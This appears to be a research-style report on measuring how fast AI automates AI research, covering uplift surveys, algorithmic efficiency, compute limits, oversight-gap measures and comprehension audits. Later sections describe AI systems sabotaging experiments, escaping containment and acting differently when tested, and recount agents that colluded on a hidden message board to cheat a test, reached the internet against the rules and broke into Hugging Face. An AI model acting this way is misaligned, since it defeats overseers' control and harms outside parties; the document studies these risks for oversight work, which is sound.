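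OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their AI coding agents. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team or 30 per cent of its computing power. If 60 people with agents are worth as much as 100 without them, the parallel labour acceleration is 100/60, or about 1.7. This is much closer to the result of METR's survey than to Anthropic's fourfold figure. It is still an opinion about a hypothetical sacrifice, but OpenAI's question is better because it is clear what the number means.

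### Counts from inside the laboratories

Laboratories can also measure how much of their work AI does. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90 per cent or more, but their estimate includes scripts and experimental code. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain.

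The share of code written by AI is hard to convert into a research speedup, even if the share is measured perfectly. Suppose that coding is 40 per cent of the work, as before, and AI does 80 per cent of the coding instantly. The work as a whole then goes 1 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2) ≈ 1.5 times as fast. Time spent reviewing and correcting the code would lower this figure. The share also can't exceed 100 per cent, so it will soon stop reflecting improvements in AI.

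Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures the share of the company's AI research and development, including work other than coding, that Claude "leads" under human supervision. It rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. If that 26 per cent took no human time and the mix of work stayed the same, research and development overall would be at most 1/0.74 ≈ 1.4 times as fast. The gain is smaller if Claude mostly leads work that nobody would otherwise have done. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so a new model that gave higher ratings could raise the index without any change in the work. People could check for this by rating a random sample themselves and using one fixed model to re-rate the early and late months.

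OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks of up to a few days under human direction. In its November figures, agents' success rate on tasks of two to four hours was double the 23 per cent recorded in March, and on tasks of four to eight hours it had risen from 13 to 35 per cent. Success varied widely by kind of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 29 per cent for building environments to train and test models and 25 per cent for writing code to run finished models. Staff credited people with most of the key ideas behind the company's two latest flagship models, though one researcher said that an agent had suggested important ones.

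Case studies show more clearly how AI agents perform without a set target. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both of the resulting papers. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome.

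Anthropic's agents did far better on an AI safety problem, getting a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 per cent of the gap between a poor baseline and an ideal result, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of computing power, whereas two researchers closed 23 per cent in about a week. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule for the agents, and the result still didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models. Three projects are too few to estimate a success rate, but they are consistent with METR's finding that models are weakest at tasks that require judging what is worth doing.

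### How much faster staff would double the pace

Even if a laboratory knew exactly how much AI sped up its staff, it would still have to work out how much that sped up AI progress as a whole. Published answers differ by a factor of eight. This calculation matters in practice because Anthropic treats a doubling of the pace of progress as a warning threshold.

Anthropic wrote in its technical report on Mythos Preview (the "system card") that doubling overall progress would take an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe". Its staff had reported an uplift of about fourfold, which implies that roughly 40-fold would be needed. Greenblatt thinks about fivefold would be enough, and he reads the model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as requiring about eightfold.

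His calculation has two steps. He first assumes that the pace of AI research depends on serial labour acceleration and experimental compute:

research pace = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

With compute unchanged, staff who work four times faster raise the research pace to 4^0.55 ≈ 2.1 times. He then assumes that better algorithms account for two thirds of AI progress, and larger training runs, which carry on as before, for the other third. So

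overall pace = 2/3 × research pace + 1/3

and the fourfold speed-up gives about 1.75. To double the overall pace, the research pace has to reach 2.5, which takes a labour speed-up of about 5.3.

The exponent of 0.55 is the weakest part. Greenblatt considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. At 0.3 the required speed-up is about 21-fold, and at 0.7 it is less than fourfold. He trusts the formula only for increases of less than about 30-fold, and he assumes that faster staff can partly make up for a shortage of experiments. If they can't, as in the more pessimistic of the models that Whitfill and Wu tested, perhaps no labour speed-up would be enough. He calls his formula a simplified version of the AI Futures model, with somewhat different constants. As far as he could tell, Anthropic had published no model behind its figure.

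Greenblatt's formula can be used to work out how much weight each of the three answers implies for labour. The exponents in the second and third rows are calculated backwards from the answers; AI Futures and Anthropic did not publish them. The 40-fold figure is also outside the range for which Greenblatt trusts the formula.

| Whose conversion | Labour speed-up that doubles progress | Exponent on labour | Labour speed-up that gives 1.8 times the pace |
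| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greenblatt | about 5 | 0.55 | about 4 |
| AI Futures, as Greenblatt reads it | about 8 | 0.44 | about 6 |
| Anthropic's system card | about 40 | 0.25 | about 24 |

The last column allows a rough test. In November 2026, after studying Anthropic's data, METR estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace on well-defined tasks, with a range from 1.3 to 3. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level. By Anthropic's conversion, that would require staff to work about 24 times faster, which is double the highest answers in the internal polls. By Greenblatt's conversion, they would need to work only about four times faster.

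This counts against the 40-fold figure but doesn't refute it. At the low end of METR's range, even Anthropic's conversion would require a speed-up of only about 3.5 times. METR also compared the pace with a period when AI was already helping a little, and it warned that its index could exaggerate the real improvement. The result surprised some forecasters, including Greenblatt. He had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

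Part of the dispute may come from a difference in scale. Greenblatt suggests that Anthropic's survey may mostly capture impressions, so a 40-fold speed-up on the survey may not be 40-fold in his formula. If staff reported a 4-fold speed-up when the true figure was 1.55-fold, and exaggerated in the same proportion on a logarithmic scale at higher values, an answer of 40-fold would correspond to a true speed-up of about 3.2-fold. Anthropic's conversion would then require a smaller true speed-up than Greenblatt's. Nobody can tell which reading is right until Anthropic says what its staff thought they were estimating.

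### A trial of successive models

Cunningham and colleagues call for a randomised trial to measure how much extra AI capability raises productivity. Some research teams would use a laboratory's newest model and others the previous one, so nobody would have to work without AI. The trial would also measure how much the *next* improvement in AI adds to research, which is the quantity needed to test the condition for self-sustaining acceleration.

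The laboratory should randomly assign whole projects rather than single tasks, because researchers can use time saved on one task to work on another. It should give both groups the same budget for computing power and for running the models, or the group with the newer model may make more progress just by using more of these resources. It should also choose the outcome measure before the trial starts. For work on training methods, this could be the reduction in computing power needed to reach a given score, confirmed in fresh runs by people who don't know which model the team used. Without this confirmation, the laboratory could mistake noise for a gain from the model, as METR nearly did with GPT-5, or credit the model for exploiting the scoring rule.

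Detecting a small gain requires a large trial. Suppose the lengths of similar projects typically vary by a factor of about 1.65 in either direction. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 15 per cent gain at the usual significance level, a laboratory would need about 200 projects in each group. That is feasible for day-long tasks but hardly feasible for month-long projects, and short tasks provide little evidence about how AI affects the choice of what to work on.

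The trial needs far fewer projects if the models it compares are further apart on the index. If each index point adds 15 per cent, four points add 75 per cent, and about 13 projects in each group would be enough to detect it. The result would be an average over the four points, so it could miss a recent rise in the gain from each point. A laboratory that repeated the comparison every few releases could see whether that average was growing.

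## Measuring research inputs and the pace of progress

A trial of successive models would not measure the return to research, which the condition for self-sustaining acceleration also needs. Cunningham and colleagues calculate it from two growth rates, both in natural logarithms:

return to research = growth of algorithmic efficiency / growth of research effort

Research effort combines human researchers, experimental compute and the inference compute that runs AI researchers. Its growth rate is the average of the three inputs' growth rates, weighted by their shares of research spending. If a laboratory spends 40 per cent of its research budget on staff and 60 per cent on compute, and in one year doubles its staff and quadruples its compute, the logarithm of research effort rises by 0.4 × ln 2 + 0.6 × ln 4 ≈ 1.1, so effort roughly triples. If algorithmic efficiency also triples that year,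 the return to research, which is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of effort, is about 1.

The formula is exact only while algorithmic progress is steady. It understates the return at the start of an acceleration, because a jump in research effort takes time to produce better algorithms. Suppose the true return is 1, and research effort grows ninefold in a year after tripling every year before that. In Jones's equation, with both exponents set to 1, algorithmic efficiency would grow only fivefold that year, and the formula would give a return of ln 5 / ln 9 ≈ 0.73.

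### How fast algorithmic efficiency grows

Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026) reviews the published estimates. The oldest estimate in the table comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the threefold figure that Cunningham and colleagues use. Three others come from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper that the Epoch Capabilities Index is based on.

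| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly growth | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI's 2024 study | Main training run | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| *A Rosetta Stone*, main method | Mostly the main training run | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| *A Rosetta Stone*, direct observation | Mostly the main training run | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
| *A Rosetta Stone*, simple regression | Mostly the main training run | 20-fold | 7 to 40 |
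| Ho's best guess | All training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

Some of these estimates come from picking a capability level and tracking the least compute any model needed to reach it. Few models qualify at any one level, so a single pair can produce an absurd result. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating that fivefold monthly gain over a year gives 5^12, or about 244 million-fold.

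Other estimates come from statistical models that relate capability to compute and release date. In one such model, Ho assumed that every laboratory's software was equally good at any given time, an assumption he now calls clearly false. Parker Whitfill argued that correcting it could lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

The estimates also differ in what they count as progress. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly the compute needed to match an earlier model falls. Later models have an advantage because they can learn from the output of more capable ones. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of the model it imitated and used 3 per cent of the training compute. Researchers usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model, so the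 imitation looks like a thirtyfold gain in efficiency. But Ho points out that this technique doesn't let a laboratory reach new capabilities with the compute it already has. Catch-up estimates are therefore probably too high to use for progress at the frontier.

Better training data also account for some of the gains, and Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that they account for most of them. He notes that Scale AI and Surge AI, two data-labeling companies, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from large laboratories as far as he could tell. He thinks it plausible that laboratories' spending on data grows three- to fourfold a year. The three inputs to research effort exclude this spending. The omission makes little difference if data spending grows at the same rate as the other inputs, but if it grows faster, the calculation overstates the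 return to research.

Outsiders cannot measure progress in post-training (the further training after the main run) because the laboratories publish so little about the compute it uses. Ho's tenfold guess allows for this progress, which the threefold estimate leaves out.

With research inputs tripling each year, Ho's range of 2 to 50 gives a return to research between 0.6 and 3.6, and his best guess gives 2.1. Yet after his review, he considered a software explosion less likely than before, because much of the measured progress may depend on growing training compute.

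### Why spending shares can stand in for elasticities

A proper average of the inputs' growth rates weights each one by the elasticity of research effort to that input. Nobody has measured these elasticities, so Cunningham and colleagues use each input's share of spending instead.

This works if the laboratory gets as much research as possible for its money. Suppose it spends $60 million on computing power and $40 million on staff. At the best mix, the last dollar buys the same amount of research wherever it goes, or the laboratory would move money from one input to the other. One per cent more computing power costs $600,000 and one per cent more staff costs $400,000, so the extra computing power must add one and a half times as much research. If 1 per cent more of everything adds 1 per cent to research effort, the elasticities have to be 0.6 and 0.4, the same as the spending shares. In symbols,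 for an input X with price p,

share of X = pX / total spending = (∂R/∂X) × X / R = elasticity of R to X

Because research effort has no natural unit, we can assume without loss of generality that 1 per cent more of every input produces 1 per cent more effort. The return to research then captures any diminishing returns to effort as a whole.

The argument fails when a laboratory can't buy all the computing power it wants. Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), states that customers have consistently wanted more computing power than the company had, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Anthropic divides its chips between customers and researchers, so when it uses a chip for research, it gives up the revenue that chip could have earned. In the first half of 2026, it took in $16.3 billion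 and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, or nearly seven dollars of revenue for each dollar of serving cost. An additional chip would have earned less than the average one, but computing power was probably still worth more to Anthropic than it paid. If that value were twice the price, the elasticities in the example would be 0.75 and 0.25.

A laboratory can also be wrong about what helps research. Its spending shares then reflect its managers' beliefs about each input, which Cunningham and colleagues still consider informative. But managers who overrate large experiments will overspend on them, and an outsider who treats the shares as elasticities will overrate those experiments too.

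Even accurate input shares describe only the current mix of computing power and labour. If the two are poor substitutes, the elasticity of research output to AI labour will fall as AI labour becomes plentiful, and researchers cannot tell from this year's accounts how fast it will fall.

### The data request

Cunningham and colleagues list the figures that laboratories could publish. The table covers the ones that bear most directly on inputs and efficiency.

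| Quantity | What outsiders have | Main weakness | What the laboratories could publish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithmic efficiency | The estimates above | Uncertain training compute for models since 2024 | Training compute of new models |
| Human researchers | Total staff, growing two- to threefold a year | Not everyone on the staff does research | Staff by seniority, with researchers and engineers counted separately |
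| Experimental compute | An estimate for OpenAI in 2024, and a few for other developers | A share of compute, not of spending | Spending by research area and year |
| Inference compute for research | No spending figures | | Spending by research area and year |
| All research spending | Estimates for several laboratories from public filings | No suitable price index | Yearly spending, with a price index |
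| Data | Revenue of some suppliers | Covers only part of the spending | Spending on data |

The measured share of compute spent on research depends heavily on definitions. The OpenAI estimate attributes 90 per cent of the company's research and development compute in 2024 to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs, while the press report that Whitfill and Wu relied on puts research at only a quarter of the total. Both figures could be right if most of the compute that the press report counted as training went into models that OpenAI never released.

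Measuring research inputs from spending requires a price index, because chips get cheaper while salaries don't. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's research and development spending rose about fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. If computing power took 60 per cent of that budget and became 30 per cent cheaper, while everything else became 10 per cent more expensive, the quantity of research inputs grew about sixfold. If algorithmic efficiency tripled over the same period, the return to research would be about 0.6, well below the 1 that Cunningham and colleagues assumed.

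Anthropic's filing appeared a month after their paper and supplies some of the data they asked for. Tom's Hardware estimates from it that at least $5.93 billion of the company's $8.95 billion compute bill for the half-year went on training, research and internal use. R&D World puts Anthropic's total research and development spending for the same period at $9.74 billion. If the company booked the full $5.93 billion as research and development, compute made up about 61 per cent of that spending, close to the two thirds that Ho and Whitfill used for OpenAI. But the model requires separate figures for final training runs, experiments and running Claude for researchers, and the filing doesn't break these out.

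The figure for inference is the most serious gap. OpenAI said in July 2026 that coding models' share of its research compute had grown a hundredfold in six months, but it did not give the starting share. Because the share can't exceed 100 per cent, it must have started at 1 per cent or less, but it could have ended almost anywhere. Suppose that OpenAI's other research inputs were tripling each year. If inference rose from 0.01 to 1 per cent of research spending, total research effort grew about 3.1-fold a year. If it rose from 0.2 to 20 per cent, the rate was about eightfold. With algorithmic efficiency tripling each year, the formula gives a return to research of 0.96 in the first case and 0.53 in the second. A larger share lowers this estimate but would also strengthen the feedback from better models to research, so outsiders can't tell whether the missing number would raise or lower the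 overall result.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues consider some of these figures relatively straightforward for companies to track: headcount, the distribution of compute and the share of research spending that goes to capital. Outsiders can already estimate some of them. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a database of staff and compute and a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's job postings. However, outsiders can't learn from job postings how much a laboratory spends on running its own models.

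### Experiments on whether compute limits research

Better accounts would still not show how much a shortage of computing power would limit progress if AI labour were abundant. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calculates that software progress could reach at most about 30 times its present pace if the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power is about 0.83. That ceiling corresponds to spending split about equally between the two. If computing power takes 61 per cent of spending, as it may at Anthropic, the ceiling falls to about 12 times the present pace.

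Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of the elasticity support opposite conclusions. Ho and Whitfill conclude in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that experiments are now the best way to improve the evidence.

In the most direct experiment that Cunningham and colleagues propose, a laboratory gives its teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute and compares their progress. They acknowledge that this would be expensive. A cheaper version varies the amount of AI labour instead of reassigning staff, but agents may run out of ideas before they run out of compute, as they seemed to in METR's speedrun tests. If extra agents added nothing, the laboratory would have to check whether extra compute helped them before concluding that a shortage of compute was the cause.

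The cheapest version is a survey asking managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and twice both. If the product of the gains from doubling each input separately is less than the gain from doubling both, the inputs are poor substitutes. The table shows how research effort would change if compute took 60 per cent of spending. Doubling both inputs doubles research effort in every row.

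| Elasticity of substitution | Twice the researchers | Twice the compute | Ten times the researchers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.43 | 1.56 |
| 1 | 1.32 | 1.52 | 2.51 |
| 2 | 1.36 | 1.56 | 3.48 |

Answers about doubling the number of researchers are useful only if managers can tell a 25 per cent gain from a 36 per cent gain. The developers in METR's 2025 trial misjudged the effect of AI on their own speed by far more than this difference. Asking about a tenfold increase would separate the cases much better, but few managers have experienced one. This favours the trial with AI labour, because a laboratory can multiply its agents by ten in an afternoon.

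Another possible test is to compare the progress of a laboratory's teams just before and just after new chips arrive. Anthropic links its recent revenue growth to computing capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, so the date when new capacity arrives has little to do with how research is going that month. The comparison would have to allow for the months that some projects take to show results.

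Ho suggests three further lines of work: testing individual innovations at larger scales, studying how compute shortages affect software progress, and estimating progress in post-training. The large-scale tests would check the extrapolation by Gundlach and colleagues, who had little compute. A laboratory could test much larger models than they did, in runs that are small by its standards.

### The index as a detector of acceleration

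The Epoch Capabilities Index could show an acceleration without any help from the laboratories, because it needs only models' benchmark scores. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, it uses item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. A standard version of the theory predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

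where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a sets how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Fitting all the scores together puts every model on one scale, even if the oldest and newest models have no benchmark in common. An acceleration would appear as a steeper rise in the best score over time.

How much the yearly rise increases depends on what has sped up. Algorithmic efficiency triples each year, which adds about 7 points, and training compute grows four- to fivefold, which adds about 10. If algorithmic progress suddenly doubled in speed, the yearly rise would go from about 17 points to 24, an increase of only about 40 per cent.

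The table gives rough estimates of how many months it would take to detect such a change. They assume one new reading a month, a well-established earlier trend and an 80 per cent chance of detection at the usual significance level. The scatter, meaning how far readings typically fall from the trend, is invented.

| Change in the yearly rise | Scatter of 2 points | Scatter of 4 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
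| From 17 to 24 points | 6 months | 10 months |
| From 17 to 34 points | 4 months | 6 months |

Not knowing when the change began adds about two months to the first row. Readings from related models would add more, because their errors tend to go in the same direction.

A gradual acceleration is harder to detect than a sudden one. Epoch AI notes that its detection method assumes a single breakpoint, whereas real accelerations might be more continuous. In the 17-month acceleration implied by the estimates of Chan, Winter and colleagues, the index would be only about 1 point above its old trend after eight months and about 5 points above after a year. With a scatter of 2 points, an observer could be reasonably confident after about twelve months that progress had accelerated. Progress would by then be nearly three times as fast as it was originally, and five months later it would be ten times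 as fast. Laboratories also use some models internally before releasing them, which would delay the public signal further.

A single index can also miss an acceleration in the skills that matter for AI research. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single scale with four. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract reasoning tests and little better than chance on hard science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern, so no single ranking can fit both. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work. None of them, including the index's top two, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard it expects of employees.

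A clear change in slope would not be enough to identify its cause. The index would steepen by the same amount if training compute grew about 13-fold a year instead of four- to fivefold, or if algorithmic progress became twice as fast. Distinguishing between the two requires data on the training compute of recent models, which is the first item in the data request.

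## From faster progress to catastrophe: measuring oversight and severity

Even a perfect measurement of how much AI progress accelerates would not show how much harm could result. Chan, Winter and colleagues describe three ways harm could occur: society's defences could fall behind, people could lose control of AI systems, and checks on power could erode.

### Three routes to harm

Defending against a new danger often involves physical work that AI can do little to speed up. For example, AI could help people design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people must make vaccines and give them dose by dose. Chan and colleagues think attack and defence could keep pace with each other in hacking because both are largely digital, although slow procedures may hold defenders back.

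Suppose a dangerous capability would appear in four years at today's pace, and the defence against it takes one year of research and two years of manufacturing. If work on the defence starts now, it is ready a year early. If AI makes all research five times faster, the capability appears in under ten months. The defence still takes 2.2 years, so society faces the capability without a defence for about 17 months.

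Assessors could measure such delays for known dangers, such as the days it takes to repair a software flaw or the months it takes to produce a vaccine. They could also measure how soon a new capability spreads. Edwards and Emberson (2026), whom Chan and colleagues cite, put models that anyone can download about four months behind the best closed ones. By contrast, *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. Nobody can measure the delay for unidentified dangers, or say how many attackers would exploit that delay.

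People could lose control of AI systems because automating AI research weakens their oversight of it. Researchers who do less of the work have fewer chances to notice a problem, and they may lose the expertise to fix it. An AI system with unintended goals could then corrupt the training of its successors or escape the environment built to contain it. Clymer and colleagues add that it might falsify safety experiments or use the company's chips for unauthorised research. Laboratories can count only the attempts at such actions that they detect and the errors they later find, and nobody has observed how a system far more capable than people would behave.

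Checks on power work only while nobody can vastly outthink everybody else. With much better AI, a state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and a rival that expected this might attack first. People with secret access to the best models might use them to persuade key officials. In the longer run, leaders who had automated the work of government would need fewer people's cooperation to seize or keep power. Assessors could record how many people must approve a large training run, how many have access to the strongest internal model, and how many months that model is ahead of rival models. But these figures only measure the opportunity to seize power, and nobody knows how long a lead has to be before it is decisive.

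### The oversight gap

The most detailed measurement proposals concern loss of control, because laboratories could collect much of the evidence during their ordinary work. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues define oversight of AI research as understanding the process and exercising informed control over it. The oversight gap is the difference between the oversight AI research needs and what it gets. A company with skilled reviewers and good monitoring tools can still have a large gap if it skips reviews to save time or money.

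Automation could narrow the gap or widen it. AI agents leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor them continuously, which human staff wouldn't accept. Researchers who no longer do routine work could spend more time checking results. But agents also produce far more code and experiments to check, their mistakes may be harder for people to spot, and faster progress raises the stakes of each decision.

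The table shows six of the measures that Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose for finding out which effect is stronger.

| Measure | What a laboratory would record | How it could mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | How far AI shaped each decision to start a training run, divide up computing power or release a model, and how people checked its advice | Staff may play down AI's part |
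| Researchers' time | Hours spent on research, on directing agents and on reviewing their output | Hours don't show how carefully people read |
| Errors that escaped review | Defects in a random sample of AI-produced work, how serious they are and how long people took to find them | Checks designed for human errors may miss those that AI makes |
| Subversion incidents | Attempts by AI to sabotage experiments, plant hidden weaknesses in code or manipulate results | AI may hide its attempts, and a misunderstanding can look like sabotage |
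| AI permissions | The actions that AI may take without human approval | Practice may be laxer than the rules |
| Safety progress relative to capability progress | How much AI helps with each kind of research, from tests and staff surveys | Progress in safety is harder to measure |

Of these, the check on escaped errors comes closest to measuring the gap. Suppose a laboratory re-examines 500 randomly chosen pieces of AI-written code that passed review and finds serious defects in 10 of them. If it accepts 5,000 such pieces a week, about 100 seriously defective pieces get through each week. If output then doubles and the defect rate stays at 2 per cent, about 200 get through, but a laboratory that published only the percentage would not reveal the increase.

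A count of subversion incidents misses the attempts that nobody noticed, but another of the proposed measures could help correct for them. The laboratory instructs a model to sabotage work in a copy of its research environment and records how often its monitoring catches the model. If the monitoring catches 60 per cent of these planted attempts, 12 detected incidents in real work imply about 20 attempts. But a model that chose to sabotage research might be stealthier than one following instructions. If the monitoring caught only 20 per cent of real attempts, the same 12 incidents would imply 60 attempts.

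Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend reading the measures together, because a growing role for AI in major decisions would be much more worrying if the rate of defects was also rising. They also warn that many of the measures lag behind events, so a laboratory might see a bad trend only when it had little time left to respond. Companies would collect most of the data, and some might fear government intervention and understate how much they had automated.

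### Whether safety research keeps pace

Faster AI progress could also reduce the risk, because AI systems can work on defences and safety research. Anthropic's agents have already beaten human researchers on one safety research problem. AI could write better monitoring tools, find software flaws before attackers do and help forecast attacks. Chan and colleagues add that the spread of AI capabilities could help preserve checks on power, and that advances in fields where defence is easier than attack could make the world more stable.

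This is a good reply to the view that speed alone is the danger, but whether it succeeds depends on how much AI speeds up safety research compared with capabilities research. There is some reason to expect safety research to gain less, because a model under study may hide its misbehaviour, which makes it hard to tell whether a safety method has worked.

Suppose developing each new model takes 12 months and the safety work on it takes 9. If AI makes development four times faster and safety work three times faster, both take three months and the safety team has no time to spare. If AI makes both four times faster, the safety work still finishes first, but only about three weeks ahead instead of three months. Three weeks would probably be too short for people to read the results and decide what to do.

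Laboratories could start comparing the two speed-ups now by asking safety and capability teams the same survey questions about uplift. They could also test models on both kinds of research, but someone would first have to develop more tests of safety research. However, a company might take more risks if the results led it to believe that its safety research was comfortably ahead.

### Comprehension audits

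A laboratory could collect all these figures and still not know when to stop. Anthropic and OpenAI have published data on how much of their research AI does and how often people have to intervene. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that neither company has proposed what level of these measures would trigger limits. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that compresses two years of progress into one, but this concerns the pace of research rather than how well people oversee it.

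Bodkin and colleagues propose an audit with a built-in trigger. An independent auditor selects a piece of research, such as a change to the way a laboratory trains its models, and questions the people responsible for it in a meeting similar to a thesis defence. The meeting takes place at short notice so they can't cram. They may use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions. Between them, they must thoroughly understand the design, what the code does and why they made their choices, and they must be familiar with the results. They don't have to explain a model's behaviour beyond what the field already knows.

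If they fail, the laboratory pauses the work and every release that depends on it until they have learned what they were missing. After repeated failures, the whole unit loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw affected releases. Staff can appeal, and managers may not punish them for a poor result.

The idea builds on a 2025 principle from Clymer and colleagues that developers should thoroughly understand how they train and test their systems by the time AI automates most of the work. Clymer and colleagues define that time as the point where a laboratory would lose more by giving up AI agents than by laying off half its engineers and researchers. OpenAI's staff said they would give up 40 per cent of their team to keep their coding agents, so by their own estimate the company was close to that point.

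Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs that human attention is already declining, using open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code submitted by a typical regular contributor rose by 183 per cent. People still reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, but comments per thousand lines of code fell to 46 per cent of their early-2024 level for those changes, and to 36 per cent for changes made with AI.

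Multiplying these figures suggests that reviewers wrote at least as many comments as before, but spread them over nearly three times as much code. If so, the oversight gap widened, because people supplied about the same amount of oversight while the need for it grew. This is a rough inference, because the figures cover different groups of contributors, and AI may write longer code that needs fewer comments per line. Laboratories may also review code differently from open-source projects, though Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that he barely looks at raw code any more.

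No laboratory has yet tried a comprehension audit. An auditor who depends on the company for fees or access may be reluctant to fail it. The audit also deliberately leaves out dangerous flaws inside the model, which people can miss even when they understand their work well. Bodkin and colleagues quote a researcher who objects more broadly that the more concrete red lines are, the less they have to do with the actual worry about an intelligence explosion. The audit is open to this objection, but it tests something people need in order to oversee research.

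### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. But about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board, according to Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators. They worked together for several days on ways to cheat in the test.

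OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message to 12 May. Later that month, a team at the company noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. In early July the agents caused an outage, and the security team's repairs happened to wipe the message board, but the agents soon rebuilt it.

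Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported. OpenAI linked the break-in to one of its models on 20 July, almost ten weeks after the first message.

The incident is evidence that safeguards can fail together. The leaders who dealt with the July outage didn't know about the message board that colleagues had already seen, so an earlier failure to pass on information weakened the later response. The agents' behaviour wasn't independent either. They shared their discoveries, and OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around restrictions. If OpenAI had three independent chances to stop the agents and missed each with probability one half, it would miss all three only one time in eight. If missing one chance made it more likely to miss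 the next, it would miss all three more often.

The incident doesn't show how often safeguards would fail in normal use, because OpenAI was running the models with reduced safeguards on tasks that called for hacking. Outsiders have also checked only part of what happened. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. OpenAI defined the period of the incident as 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the warnings of May and June.

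Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during tests, and METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. But calculating a rate also requires knowing how many times an incident could have happened. Thirty incidents would be a rate of one in a thousand if there were 30,000 risky runs, but one in a million if there were 30 million. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, which would at least make the counts more consistent.

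Even a reliable incident rate would not be enough to estimate the rate of catastrophe. None of these incidents ended in catastrophe, so they provide no data on how often an escape from a test would lead to one. Multiplying the incident rate by a guess at that probability would give a result that depended mostly on the guess.

### What a clean record can show

The absence of catastrophes is also evidence, but usually weak evidence. Suppose that a safeguard fails with probability p in each of n independent trials. The probability of seeing no failures is then (1 − p)^n. If a value of p would make a clean record less than 5 per cent likely, statisticians reject that value with 95 per cent confidence. The highest value that survives is given by

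(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works well when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about 3 million trials without a failure.

A small number of trials rules out very little. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that 17 random audits a quarter would almost certainly detect a problem that affected a quarter of a laboratory's research. But if all 17 audited teams passed, up to 16 per cent of the research could still fail. If we count each year as a trial, two years of heavily automated AI research without a catastrophe would be compatible with a yearly probability of catastrophe of up to 78 per cent. That figure may be implausibly high, but the clean record alone can't exclude it.

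The bound also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the case of interest. A test of 1,200 agents that share their discoveries may be closer to one independent trial than to 1,200. Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and behave differently, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to real work. The four-link chain concerns a large acceleration, and a million safe runs of today's models under ordinary conditions can't show how well safeguards would work during one.

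### How bad a catastrophe could be

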